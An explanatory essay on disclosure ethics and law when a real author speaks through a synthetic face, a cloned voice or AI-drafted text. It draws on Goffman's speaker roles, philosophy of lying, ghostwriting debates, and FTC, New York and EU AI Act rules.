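# Honest disclosure when a real author uses a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or AI-drafted text

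## Who writes, who appears and who answers for a message

People have long delivered messages using words, names or faces that aren't their own. Politicians read out speeches that their staff wrote, novelists publish under invented names, and puppeteers talk through puppets. AI systems have made this cheap and often hard to spot. Someone can type a script and have software read it aloud in a copy of their own voice. They can put a generated face on a video, or give a language model a page of notes and publish the article it writes. In all of these cases, a real person's message reaches its audience through something artificial.

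Disclosure here means any statement to the audience about how a message was made or who is behind it. The most familiar form is a label, a short notice such as "AI-generated" attached to the item. If the item is a fake photograph of a riot that never happened, a label tells the audience most of what they need to know. A label is less adequate when the item has a real author, because the audience may then want to know several different things, and people who argue about disclosure often have different ones in mind. Most of the vocabulary for telling these apart comes from a sociologist who was writing about ordinary talk.

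### Taking the speaker apart

In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk*, Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the word "speaker" covers several functions that usually go together. The *animator* is the body that produces the sound, which Goffman called "the talking machine". The *author* chose the sentiments and the words. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish, someone "committed to what the words say".

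In everyday conversation one person does all of this, and listeners take that for granted. Goffman found the assumption so natural that he kept using "speaker" for the combination. Lecture audiences also suppose that the person at the podium wrote the text and believes it. But many exceptions are older than computers. Anyone who reads a deposition aloud voices words they did not help write and perhaps opinions they do not share. In Goffman's example of a simultaneously translated speech, the interpreter supplies the voice, the person at the podium stands by the claims, and a speechwriter may have written the sentences, so one utterance can involve three people.

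Charles Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, applied the scheme to a recorded conversation. A woman named Ann tells friends about a visit to a couple's new house, where her husband Don asked the hosts whether they had picked out the wallpaper or had been forced to accept it. When Ann repeats the question, the voice is hers, but Don is the author. He is also the principal, because everyone at the table still holds him responsible for the insult. Don is also what Goffman calls a *figure*, a character in the world that the talk describes. Goffman allowed that a speaker can quote someone "human or mythical", so a figure need not exist, and an invented influencer is a figure of the mythical kind.

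Goodwin admired Goffman's model of the speaker but thought his treatment of listeners was poor. Goffman only sorts hearers into types, whereas the video shows Don covering his mouth and turning towards the group just before the embarrassing quotation. Listeners are actively working out who is talking and in what capacity. The same criticism applies to synthetic media. A list of roles describes how a message was produced, but only interviews and experiments can show how an audience understands it.

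Another complaint is about listing categories at all. By Goodwin's account, Levinson expanded Goffman's categories considerably in 1988, and Hanks objected two years later that many of the types come from one simple operation, nesting one speech situation inside another, as in quotation. Goffman's core split into animator, author and principal has held up better than the rest. In *Reframing Footing*, Jack Sidnell finds an almost bewildering range of phenomena under the heading of footing and takes that split to be the central idea.

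### Four roles

Goffman's author picks both the sentiments and the words, but AI drafting can separate those two jobs. It helps to keep *author* for the person who decides what a message says, whether or not they chose the wording, and to add the term *drafter* for whoever or whatever composed the wording. A drafter can be the author, a ghostwriter or an AI model.

The *performer* is the person whose voice or movement delivers the message. This is narrower than Goffman's animator, which could be any sounding box. A loudspeaker playing a synthetic voice is an animator in his sense, but the message has no performer. The difference matters to audiences who want to know whether a human being delivered the message.

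The last role is the *answerable person*, the person or body that takes responsibility for the message and bears the consequences if it is false. Goffman's principal is close to this, but he combined belief in a message with commitment to it, and in organisations one often exists without the other. A press officer may privately doubt a statement for which the company must answer. Software can fill the drafter's role but not this one, because nobody can dismiss a language model or collect damages from it.

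The table below puts five cases through the four roles. It describes the typical version of each.

| Case | Author | Drafter | Performer | Answerable person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician reading a ghostwritten speech | Politician | Speechwriter | Politician | Politician |
| VTuber, a live streamer who appears as an animated character | The person behind the character | The same person, talking off the cuff | The same person | The same person, and any agency that manages them |
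| Company head shown as an AI avatar | Company head | Company head, staff or an AI model | Nobody | Company head and company |
| Expert signing an AI-drafted article | Expert | AI model | Nobody (it is a text) | Expert, and usually the publisher |
| Invented influencer run by an agency | Agency and its client | Agency staff or an AI model | Nobody, or a hired stand-in | Agency and client |

A VTuber's cartoon face is the most obviously artificial thing in the table, yet one person decides what to say, chooses the words, speaks them and takes the criticism afterwards. Only the performer's appearance is artificial. An invented influencer can look much the same in a screenshot but is close to the opposite case. When that character praises a face cream, no such person has ever used it, and the audience doesn't see the people who chose the claim.

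In the politician's case, someone else does only the drafting. Audiences have long been used to this, although philosophers still disagree about whether ghostwriting deceives anyone. The row assumes that the politician decided what the speech would argue. A politician who first sees the text at the podium has a weaker claim to be its author but is just as answerable for it.

The expert's row similarly assumes that the expert decided what the article claims. An expert who gives a model the argument, the evidence and the caveats, and then corrects the draft, is its author in the sense used here. One who asks for 800 words on interest rates and signs the result has accepted responsibility for claims they did not decide on. Readers may be unable to tell the two articles apart.

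Company heads already use AI stand-ins, and their role as author can shrink quickly. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. At first it helped him compose drafts, and he then let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees. While Allaire was reading drafts and choosing what to keep, he was clearly the author. When the agent answers an employee directly, he has chosen its style and sources, but nobody has decided on that particular answer, even though Circle still has to deal with the consequences.

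### How the software separates the roles

Voice cloning uses a system that has learned from recordings of many people how text corresponds to sound. The system takes a sample of a new voice, sometimes only seconds long, and represents its timbre and manner as a set of numbers. It can then produce any text in that voice, even if the voice's owner has never spoken a word of it. A related technique, voice conversion, alters a recording of one person talking so that it sounds like someone else, while keeping much of the timing and intonation. With voice conversion, a person does speak the message, but listeners will take them for somebody else.

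Avatars divide in the same way. For a VTuber, a camera or motion sensors track the performer's face and body, and software moves a drawn or three-dimensional character to match in real time. Other systems use photographs or footage of a person to generate new video in which the lips and expressions fit a soundtrack. If that soundtrack is a cloned voice reading a typed script, the video shows a person saying words that no one spoke.

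A language model writes a text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the user's instructions and the text so far. It fills in whatever the instructions leave open with patterns from its training data, so the user's share in the substance depends largely on how much they put in. "AI-drafted" can describe a text for which the user gave a detailed outline with figures and the model supplied mostly the phrasing, or one for which the user gave only a title and the model supplied the argument too.

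### What an audience might be told

Someone watching a talking face could reasonably ask whether a human performed it. A performance shows that a person made an effort, and it lets viewers judge tone and hesitation for themselves. Viewers might also ask whose views these are, who is behind the face, how the wording or image was made, and who answers for the message if it is wrong.

Each of these facts can be public while the others stay hidden. A VTuber can disclose that a real person is performing without revealing their name. A newspaper can take full responsibility for an anonymous column. A company can name itself as the source of a video without disclosing that no one was filmed.

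The label "AI-generated" describes only how something was made. If a company head approved an avatar video for staff and a fraudster made a fake of the same person asking for a bank transfer, the label would be equally true of both, so it wouldn't help an employee tell which one the boss approved. It also doesn't reliably show whether a human performed, since a generated face can follow a real person's voice and gestures.

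The icons that the European Union offers to publishers have the same limit. PayTechLaw, a legal information site, describes three. The basic icon is for cases in which AI had some part in creating a published text or a deep fake (roughly, a realistic fabrication that would pass as authentic). The second is for items that AI generated entirely, with no human-created elements and no editorial control beyond prompting. The third is for human-made material that AI has partly modified. The second icon comes closest to showing who answers for an item, since it implies that no editor had a hand in the content, but it names nobody. Yet the Commission's guidelines apply the deep-fake rules to cases with a real person behind them. Their examples, according to the trade news site PPC Land, include a synthetic avatar of a chief executive addressing employees and cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters.

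A fuller disclosure can still be short. The Datatech Times' *AI and humans will share the call centre floor in 2027* (2026), a trade news story about a vendor's forecast, has a 25-word disclosure in its page metadata. It rates the story at AI level 2 on a scale of 5 and states that an AI assistant drafted it from the company's announcement and that it was "fact-checked, edited and signed off by Mark Walker, Editorial Director". A reader who finds the disclosure learns how the text was written, where its content came from and whom to contact about a mistake. The rating is the least useful part, because it means little to anyone who has not seen the scale.

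### Labels for people and marks for machines

That disclosure sits in the page's metadata, which software reads and most visitors never see. Arguments about "labelling AI content" often blur the difference between data for software and notices for people. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) distinguishes marking, which embeds a signal in the content so that its artificial origin is detectable, from labelling, which shows people a visible notice. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, companies that provide generative systems do the marking, and organisations that use those systems to publish certain material do the labelling.

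A good label depends mostly on placement. DLA Piper lists the top corner of an image or a spot near the headline, a spoken notice at the start of audio, and repetition during long or live video for people who join late or see only a clip. Adding text also helps. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in the Commission's user tests recognised the basic icon better when text accompanied it.

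Marks have to survive copying, so for most content the code expects providers to apply two, in the hope that at least one will last. One is signed metadata, a time-stamped record of whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a digital signature that exposes tampering. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the only technology that fits this description is C2PA, an open standard for provenance records. The other is an imperceptible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that a detector can find. Metadata can disappear when a file passes from one program to another, and cropping, resizing or converting the file can damage a watermark.

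Marking is weakest for plain text. Words pasted into a web page or a chat window carry no metadata, so the code accepts a single layer of marking there. A text watermark typically works by slightly shifting the model's choice of words. A short passage has too few words for the pattern to show, and an author who rewrites an AI draft will tend to remove it. These limits affect AI-drafted articles more than avatars.

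Checking for marks is also laborious. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each provider's own detector, and signatories of the code have until February 2027 to offer a common way to access these detectors. According to the law firm Reed Smith, generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to begin marking their output. A lot of older AI material therefore circulates without a mark, so the absence of one is poor evidence that a person made something.

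Even a mark that survives identifies only the process used to make the content. The code encourages providers to add details such as the system's name, and IPTC reads it as also encouraging publishers to attach richer metadata to the C2PA record, where they could name an author or responsible editor. This step is optional, and it falls to the publisher because the company that runs the voice or image generator usually can't know who decided what the message should say.

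## When a difference between author and appearance deceives

A synthetic face or voice can be as harmless as an actor's wig, which fools nobody in the theatre. That depends on what the audience comes to believe and how far the author is responsible for that belief. Philosophers who write about lying have long studied both questions, mostly without AI in mind.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

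James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Someone who wears a wig or fakes a smile makes no statement, so on this definition they don't lie, and neither does an impostor merely by wearing a police uniform. The same is true of someone who uses a synthetic face or a cloned voice. But the caption "filmed at our head office" under a generated video would be a lie if its writer knew it was false.

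People can also mislead by telling the truth. Jennifer Saul (2021) gives two invented examples in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*. "I'm an expert on statistics" is a lie if the speaker knows it is false. "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel" can be true and still create the same false belief. A publisher could similarly announce that experienced editors check every article, hoping readers will conclude that people write the articles.

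A person can deceive without making a statement, but only if someone is fooled. A lie, by contrast, is still a lie if nobody believes it. Mahon points out that a person can deceive someone about something other than the content of what they say, for example by telling the truth in a fake accent. A cloned voice reading an honest script is very similar, because everything in the script may be accurate while listeners are wrong about who, if anyone, spoke it.

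Philosophers disagree about when silence deceives. Mahon holds that simply saying nothing can deceive but cannot be a lie. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, writing in 1977, counted letting someone keep a false belief as deception by omission, as when adults don't correct a child who believes in Santa Claus. Mahon also reports an objection to defining deception too broadly, on the grounds that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. Joseph Ellin's definition counts deliberately withholding information as deception only if the other person draws a false conclusion as a result.

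The difference between ignorance and false belief matters a good deal for AI drafting. Most readers of a press release have no opinion about who wrote it, so a company that doesn't disclose AI drafting leaves them ignorant but not mistaken. Readers of a personal column usually assume that the columnist wrote it. If a model did, they hold a false belief, and a columnist who knows this and welcomes it is deceiving them on both Chisholm and Feehan's account and Ellin's.

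An author who never claimed to have written or spoken the words may have misled people without lying, but Saul rejects the general idea that misleading is morally better than lying. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* describes her dispute with a defence drawn from Kant, on which hearers are partly responsible for the conclusions they draw. Saul answers that a mugger is no less guilty because the victim wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer finds the analogy weak, since a mugging victim needn't do anything, while a misled hearer has to form the belief. That objection is fair for elaborate insinuations but less persuasive for a cloned voice, because someone who hears a familiar voice and assumes its owner is speaking has hardly been careless.

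### The convention defence

A better defence is that no false belief arises. In Mahon's example, a servant tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home". The sentence is untrue, but both parties understand it to mean that Madam isn't receiving visitors. Defenders of pen names, stage names and ghostwriting likewise argue that everyone knows how these practices work, so nobody is fooled. But Mahon adds that the servant must believe this particular visitor understands the phrase that way, so a convention shared only among servants isn't enough.

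Common knowledge also has limits as an excuse. Saul's book defines lying without requiring an intention to deceive. It requires instead that the speaker takes the context to be one in which people guarantee the truth of what they say. A witness who denies seeing a murder still lies, even if everyone in court knows that a camera filmed him watching it. Likewise, a politician who says "I wrote every word myself" lies even to reporters who have met the ghostwriter. The convention excuses ghostwriting only because a politician at a podium normally doesn't guarantee having written the speech. The book's reviewer in Times Higher Education wondered what marks a context as one where people have implicitly promised the truth. Disputes about bylines involve much the same uncertainty, since a byline might be a promise that the words are the author's own or only that the views are.

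The longest-running argument of this kind is about speeches. Ernest Bormann, a scholar of rhetoric, attacked ghostwriting in 1961, and John Knapp and Azalea Hulbert (2017) quote him at length in *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity*. Bormann thought it inconsistent to condemn ghostwritten university papers while accepting ghostwritten speeches from presidents. His deeper complaint was that voters judge a candidate's character partly from speeches, so if three collaborators supply the quiet humour, the worldliness and the subtle mind, voters get a false impression of the candidate. Knowing that politicians in general employ speechwriters does little to help, because a listener still can't tell which qualities this one has borrowed.

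Iwona Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, takes the other side. She points out that the White House hired its first speechwriter in the 1920s, that the job has been widely known since Ted Sorensen wrote for President Kennedy, and that modern leaders don't have time to write their speeches without help. Most of the twenty speechwriters she surveyed dismissed Bormann's charge; one called it "ridiculous" and another "stupid". They work for prime ministers, ministries and companies, so they know the trade well, but their answers can't show what listeners believe. She also quotes the scholar Jerry Tarver's remark that thanking the speechwriter from the podium would badly weaken most speeches. If audiences already knew and didn't mind, thanking the speechwriter should do no harm. Perhaps the reminder only spoils the mood,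 but the remark fits at least as well with an audience that half knows someone else wrote the speech and would rather not think about it.

Don Oberdorfer made a more practical argument in The New York Times in 1964. He asked whether ghostwriting deceived citizens and answered "probably not", because televised debates and press conferences would expose an incompetent politician with a good writer (reprinted in Pro Rhetoric's *From "Oratorical Inflation" … to Rhetorical Recession?*). On this view, a ghostwritten speech is tolerable because audiences also see the speaker unscripted. A chief executive who appears to staff only as an avatar removes that safeguard.

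Conventions about authorship also differ between fields. *I was a ghost*, in the Christian magazine WORLD, accepts that the name of a president or a corporation's head on a document is shorthand for final authority over a group effort. It argues that people don't read a minister's name on a book or column the same way, and it recommends disclosure. In medicine, ghostwriting breaches the transparency that most publication guidance demands, according to *The Ethical Medical Writer*, a guide from the American Medical Writers Association. Knapp and Hulbert mention the Japanese composer Mamoru Samuragochi, who publicly apologised after another man had ghostwritten scores for him for 18 years. Music had ghostwriters before him, but no convention led his listeners to expect one.

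Even where ghostwriting is normal, not every use of it is acceptable. Several of Świątczak-Wasilewska's respondents thought that ethical trouble begins when the speaker and the writer don't work together enough. Knapp and Hulbert open their book with the head of a $50 billion company who addressed business leaders on the ethical issues facing her industry. Her speechwriter afterwards apologised privately to the host for her delivery. He had finished the speech late, and she had not seen it before she read it out. An audience that accepts professional help with a speech on ethics may still expect the speaker to have thought about the subject before giving it.

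### While the convention is still forming

There is no settled convention for AI drafting yet. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Jingchao Fang, Victoria Xiaohan Wen and Mina Lee (2026) gave 727 people short descriptions of imaginary reading and writing situations and asked whether the writer's use of AI needed disclosing. People in the reader's position thought so more often than people in the writer's position. When the writer had let the AI take the lead instead of steering it, readers were more inclined to want disclosure and writers less inclined. The participants were judging hypothetical cases, so the study doesn't show that anybody had been deceived. It does show that readers and writers don't yet share the understanding that the convention defence requires.

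There are other signs of disagreement. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) argues that the stigma is wearing off, but it also reports more than a million clicks on LinkedIn's "Seems like AI slop" button. Pro Rhetoric's *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics* doesn't settle the matter for audiences either. It has writers take responsibility for their sources, including AI, and share them as openly as their clients expect, but that clause doesn't cover what listeners expect.

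Working with a ghostwriter forces a client to have a view, whereas a language model will produce a fluent column from a one-line request. This weakens any argument that the old convention should cover models because they are only cheaper ghostwriters. Deborah Brandt, who studies literacy, interviewed ghostwriters, and a 2012 student blog post summarizing her article *Who's the President?* describes how they work. They question the client, listen for habits of speech and try to catch a "signature" style of thought. Good ones also argue, since their code commits them to confronting a client who wants to include something misleading, whereas a client who wants no argument from a model will probably get none.

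Ghostwriters are also expensive, which helps audiences guess where to expect them. People who know that senators have speechwriters have had no reason to suspect that a neighbour's wedding toast or a stranger's restaurant review was ghostwritten. Charles Grimm (2022), in *Ghostwriting as a Critical Lens*, objects that ghostwriting denies the worker credit for the writing. That objection does not apply to a model. But Grimm also found that fields such as public relations, which defend ghostwriting as ethical, hide it behind other titles in their job advertisements. A practice will take a long time to become common knowledge if its users keep quiet about it.

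### The reliance test

Convention doesn't yet settle the question, so an author has to consider what the particular audience is relying on. A workable rule is that the author should tell the audience any fact about a message's origin that it reasonably relies on and would object to being wrong about.

People rely on a fact when it affects what they do or how they judge the message, not when they are merely curious about it. The condition about objecting allows errors that people don't mind. For example, a guest lured to a surprise party relies on a false story but is usually delighted to find out. "Reasonably" excludes demands based on prejudice, such as a listener's belief that people with a certain accent are stupid. Knapp and Hulbert suggest a similar test, which asks whether the audience would feel misled if it knew about the ghostwriter, and whether the message would then be less effective.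 Their test considers only the audience's reaction, so it would also count the bigoted listener's disappointment.

Authors are badly placed to apply the rule to themselves, because they gain by deciding that nobody cares. Fang and colleagues found a split between readers and writers, which is a reason to ask a few intended readers instead. They also compared texts meant for evaluating the writer, such as cover letters, with texts for learning and for entertainment. The purpose alone made no significant difference to whether people thought disclosure necessary, which doesn't fit the rule well. If people were thinking about reliance, they ought to judge a cover letter differently from a casual blog post. They may be answering from a general principle of openness, or categories this broad may hide the differences between individual messages. Four examples suggest how large those differences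 can be.

A love letter is evidence of what the writer feels and of what the writer is like. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian loves Roxane, so his letters tell her nothing false about his feelings. But Cyrano writes them, and she falls in love with a wit that Christian doesn't have. Letters written by a model would have misled her in the same way, though a spelling check would have done her no harm. A personal letter written with someone else's help doesn't always deceive. Brandt describes writers who help immigrants with personal letters to their families. A mother who knows that her son can't write reads such a letter for his news and his affection, so she isn't deceived when a hired writer has worded it.

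When a shopkeeper says in a testimonial that some software saves her ten hours a week, readers rely on her being real and having found this when she used it. She can have help with the wording, and a synthetic voice can read it out, as long as the claim is hers. If she doesn't exist, the testimonial is worthless, and the label "AI-generated image" wouldn't reveal that, since readers could take the picture for an illustration of a real customer. In a testimonial for face cream, the picture is itself evidence, so a generated complexion deceives even when the customer is real and every word is hers.

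Readers of a technical manual rely on the instructions being right and on someone competent having checked them, and hardly any of them mind who wrote the sentences. If a heating engineer has tested every step of an AI-drafted boiler manual, the manufacturer doesn't need to disclose the AI's role. But if nobody has tested it, publishing it as a manual deceives customers, who will assume that someone competent has checked it. A "drafted with AI" label would do little to protect them from an incorrect step that causes a gas leak.

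Opinion articles are the hard case because readers rely on different things in different writers. They want a bank president's article to state the president's position, and few expect literary effort. They expect an essayist writing about grief to have written the sentences. In both cases they assume that the person signing has thought the argument through. That assumption stays true if the writer uses AI to tidy or compress the argument, but not if the writer asks it what to argue. Fang and colleagues similarly found that people thought disclosure more necessary when the writer couldn't have produced the AI's contribution alone, and when much of the AI's text went straight into the final version.

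### Three rival views

Many practitioners would say that this is too fussy, and that an audience needs only someone who answers for the content. The speechwriters in Świątczak-Wasilewska's survey repeatedly said that the speaker owns the speech. American copyright law treats the employer as the author of work done for hire. When The Wall Street Journal defended an AI-assisted op-ed in 2026, its opinion editor stressed that the argument and the opinion were the signatory's own. This view has advantages, because somebody who loses money by following bad advice needs a person to hold responsible, and it is much easier to establish who published a claim than who chose the words.

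But hidden drafting can weaken answerability. Knapp and Hulbert tell how Warren Harding, campaigning for president in 1920, realized halfway through a speech that he disagreed with it and told the crowd he hadn't written it and didn't believe it. Brandt's article describes a chief executive who disliked the result and publicly blamed the ghostwriter. Authors who hide the drafter can take credit for the text and reveal the drafter when they need an excuse. Answerability also does little for Roxane, whose complaint isn't about errors in the letters.

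Other critics hold that effort and personal wording are part of what an author offers. The media critic Dan Kennedy, in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, would require disclosure when a ghostwriter or an AI wrote a chief executive's op-ed. He thinks readers should count it against the argument if the executive couldn't be bothered to write it. He was replying to the journalist Richard Tofel, who believes that readers roughly understand how such pieces are written, so disclosure matters less than whether editors know who wrote what.

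Kennedy is more lenient about speeches, because someone who has to deliver the words will probably engage with them. Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* quotes him making the same distinction about an earlier set of op-eds, which the candidates might never have seen. A cloned voice removes even the small effort of reading a text aloud, so Kennedy's reason for trusting the speech no longer applies.

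A study by Fang and colleagues is evidence against the effort view as a general principle. How much work the writer had put in made no significant difference to whether people thought disclosure necessary. They seemed to care instead about how much the AI had contributed. But this result is an average over many imaginary situations, so it doesn't refute the view for messages where effort is the point, such as an apology, which has value partly because the sender spent an uncomfortable half hour on it.

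The philosopher Onora O'Neill offers a different challenge, that disclosure may be the wrong goal. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures she argued for less attention to "grandiose ideals of transparency" and more to limiting deception. People need ways to tell trustworthy informants from untrustworthy ones, and more information doesn't automatically provide them. Westminster Abbey's *19th Eric Symes Abbott Memorial Lecture* quotes her warning that demands for universal transparency are likely to encourage "evasions, hypocrisies and half-truths".

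A publisher could print "may contain AI-assisted material" under everything it produces. That would be transparent, but it wouldn't correct anyone's mistake about a particular article. O'Neill's argument is a reason to fix the deceptive practice where possible, for example by having the engineer test the manual or by photographing the actual customer. Disclosure is still necessary when listeners wrongly believe that a person is talking to them and the author wants to keep the synthetic voice.

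### What authors may keep to themselves

Fang and colleagues note that some writers hide their use of AI because they fear that readers will value the work less. That fear alone is a weak excuse, because an author who expects disclosure to change minds has more or less admitted that the use of AI matters to readers. The excuse is stronger when readers would react unfairly or when the truth would expose the author to harm.

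An author can withhold a name, a face and a natural voice, as VTubers do, without deceiving anyone about whether a real person is there. Readers of a novelist with a pen name may be wrong about the author's legal name, but they seldom rely on it. A pen name does not justify inventing qualifications, though. Mahon's catalogue of misleading truths includes the academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr" in the hope of passing for a physician. A pseudonymous health writer who invents a medical degree does something worse, because the claim is false. Anonymity does not justify hiding a financial interest either. An unnamed reviewer who works for the manufacturer should say so, and can do it without giving a name.

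Safety can justify giving false details as well as withholding true ones. Someone who describes a militia's crimes from inside its territory may need a false name, a false home town and a synthetic voice that suggests the wrong age or sex. Usually the author can warn the audience that some identifying details are false without saying which, as documentaries do when an actor speaks a witness's words. If an openly disguised voice would attract the militia's attention, leaving out the warning is defensible, although the omission also deceives sympathetic listeners. The danger justifies changing facts that would identify the witness, but not exaggerating what happened or presenting several people's experiences as one person's, because the audience is listening to learn what happened.

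A person who has lost their speech to illness may talk through a voice cloned from old recordings. A compulsory notice at the start of every phone call would make them discuss their health with plumbers and receptionists. Listeners on such calls rely on the words being the speaker's own, and they are. The speaker can always keep the medical reason private. They can also keep the synthetic origin of the voice private in ordinary conversation, but not where the sound itself matters, as in a singing competition or a call to a bank that identifies customers by voice. The message is still theirs if software suggests whole sentences and they pick the one that says what they mean. But if the software answers for them while they are out of the room, it is the author, despite the speaker's disability, and the other party would want to know.

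Writing in a second language is probably the most common of these reasons. The immigrants in Brandt's article also hired writers for letters to the government about housing, jobs and citizenship, because officials expected better English than the immigrants had. An official deciding on a housing application needs the applicant's correct income and number of children, and has no reasonable interest in who wrote the sentences. The applicant can therefore keep help from a neighbour or a language model private. That changes if the reader is judging the writer's English, as in an examination or an application for a translator's job. The applicant also has to know what the letter claims, because the official will hold them to it. Someone who can't read the draft well enough to catch an invented detail should have it translated back into their own language before signing.

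## What advertising law and the EU AI Act require

Some disclosures are now required by law. Advertisers in the United States must be honest about whose opinion they are presenting and whether money influenced it. New York has also required advertisements to disclose invented human figures since June 2026, and the EU AI Act has required labels on deep fakes and some AI-written text since August 2026. These rules concern different facts, so a video can comply with one and break another. American endorsement law is about whether an opinion is genuine, New York's statute is about whether the figure on the screen is a real person, and the EU provision is mainly about whether AI made the item.

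### Genuine opinions and paid ties

*Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually known as the Endorsement Guides, explains how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, interprets the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The guides aren't law in themselves, so the FTC would still have to prove in court that an advertisement was deceptive.

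An endorsement is any promotional message that consumers are likely to take for the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser, regardless of who wrote it. The FTC gives the example of an actor in an infomercial who calls a home exercise machine the most effective he has ever tried. Viewers will probably think he means it, so the line is an endorsement even if he is reading from a script. In another example, a celebrity watches a roaster undercook five chickens in a row, then tells viewers that it makes perfect chicken in twenty minutes. Both the celebrity and the advertiser are liable, even if the claim was scripted.

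A person or an AI can write every word of an endorsement, but the opinion must be the endorser's own, and anyone whom an advertisement presents as a user of the product must really use it. Experts must also have the qualifications that the advertisement implies, and must have examined the product as thoroughly as someone with that expertise normally would. A doctor who promises viewers that a drug will safely cut their cholesterol by 50 points can't rely on letters from satisfied customers. By the same reasoning, a doctor who only read an AI-drafted endorsement and found it plausible would not have done enough.

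Endorsers and advertisers must also disclose any tie between them that could affect the endorsement's credibility, unless the audience expects it. The FTC requires disclosure if a "significant minority" of the audience would be unaware of the tie. Viewers assume that a film star in a television commercial is paid, so the star doesn't have to say so, but they may not assume this about a doctor who recommends the same product on social media. Online, the disclosure has to be unavoidable. Under the Guides, a note on the influencer's profile page or behind a link marked "more" is not enough. Even a platform's own disclosure tool can fall short, for instance if it shows small white text on a pale background for five seconds, and a credit in a page's metadata would fail too.

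None of this depends on AI, but the FTC did consider invented people when it revised the Guides. Under the current wording, an endorser "could be or appear to be" an individual, group or institution. In the notice that adopted the revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the FTC explained that this covers virtual influencers, the writers of fake reviews and organisations that don't exist. An agency must therefore follow the rules even when its influencer is invented.

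A separate FTC rule on fake reviews and testimonials, in effect since October 2024, is legally binding. A business may not create or sell a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person exists, whether they used the product, or what they experienced, and it may not spread one if it knew or should have known about the misrepresentation. The FTC's template *Warning Letter* (2025) gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. Courts can set much lower amounts, as the FTC acknowledged in *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the notice that introduced the rule. The same notice mentions a celebrity investor from the television show *Shark Tank* who had received more than 100 emails from people tricked into buying fake products by the misuse of his and his colleagues' images. An unauthorised clone of him praising a product would break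 the rule because he never had the experience it describes, but a clone he approved need not break it if it voices an opinion he holds. The label "AI-generated" would not distinguish between the two.

Openly virtual influencers remain legal. The law firm BCLP, in *What the FTC’s Final Rule Means for Fake Reviews, Testimonials* (2024), reads the rule as allowing them as long as nobody materially misrepresents that they exist. It is harder to judge the experiences they claim to have, as when a virtual influencer tells her followers that a cereal she has never eaten keeps her full until lunch. The Guides' examples point in different directions. Two unnamed shoppers chatting about detergent in a commercial are obviously fictional, so their remarks aren't endorsements. But when a dog-food maker gives free food to the owner of a dog with a large social media following and asks for a mention, the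 resulting posts are endorsements, although nobody supposes that the dog wrote them. A virtual influencer whose followers take her recommendations seriously seems closer to the second example. Even if she is openly fictional, the cereal must in fact keep people full, because an endorsement can't make a claim that would be deceptive coming from the advertiser.

The provisions on pictures in the FTC's Guides come closest to a rule about synthetic faces. An advertiser may show someone other than the endorser unless the picture misrepresents something that matters. In one of the FTC's examples of a misleading picture, a parent truthfully reports that a reading programme taught their seven-year-old to read, and the advertiser illustrates the post with a child who looks four. A picture of another seven-year-old would presumably have been acceptable. The Guides are stricter about advertisements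 that claim to show "actual consumers". These should use the real customers in both sound and picture, or disclose clearly that the people shown aren't customers. A company that has a generated woman speak a real customer's words should therefore disclose that she isn't the customer, just as it would for an actor.

Disclosure does not always prevent deception. The FTC tested testimonial advertisements with the notice "Results not typical", and with a longer warning that readers were unlikely to get similar results. Neither did enough to stop people from thinking that the results were representative. The Guides therefore recommend giving the typical result, such as "the average homeowner saves $35 per month". If a manufacturer pays buyers to write positive reviews, the reviews are deceptive even when they mention the payment. In such cases the FTC has long followed the approach O'Neill advises,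 limiting deception rather than adding information.

The FTC's authority stops at commerce. A person with a synthetic face who gives strangers free advice and sells nothing is outside it.

### Synthetic performers in New York

New York's rule is much narrower. Katarina Neumann, a lawyer, describes it in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (2026) as the first state law in the US to require disclosure when a commercial advertisement features an AI-generated human. The governor signed it in December 2025 and it took effect on 9 June 2026. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) adds the duty to § 396-b, a 1965 section that was already aimed partly at dealers who advertise goods without making it clear that they are dealers.

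Anyone in the business of selling goods or services who produces an advertisement must "conspicuously disclose" that it contains a synthetic performer if they have actual knowledge that it does. A synthetic performer is a digital creation intended to give the impression of a performance by a human who isn't recognisable as any particular real performer. It can be made with generative AI or any "software algorithm", so older kinds of computer animation can count.

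The definition leaves out recognisable people. Lawyers at Croke Fairchild warn in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* that advertisers can't simply claim this as an exemption, because it depends on the facts of each advertisement. Famous faces clearly fall outside the definition. If a bank president appears in a commercial as a generated replica and viewers recognise him, § 396-b doesn't require the bank to disclose that he wasn't filmed. The act doesn't change the state's civil rights provisions on the use of a person's name and likeness, so those provisions still apply to a company that clones a well-known chef without permission.

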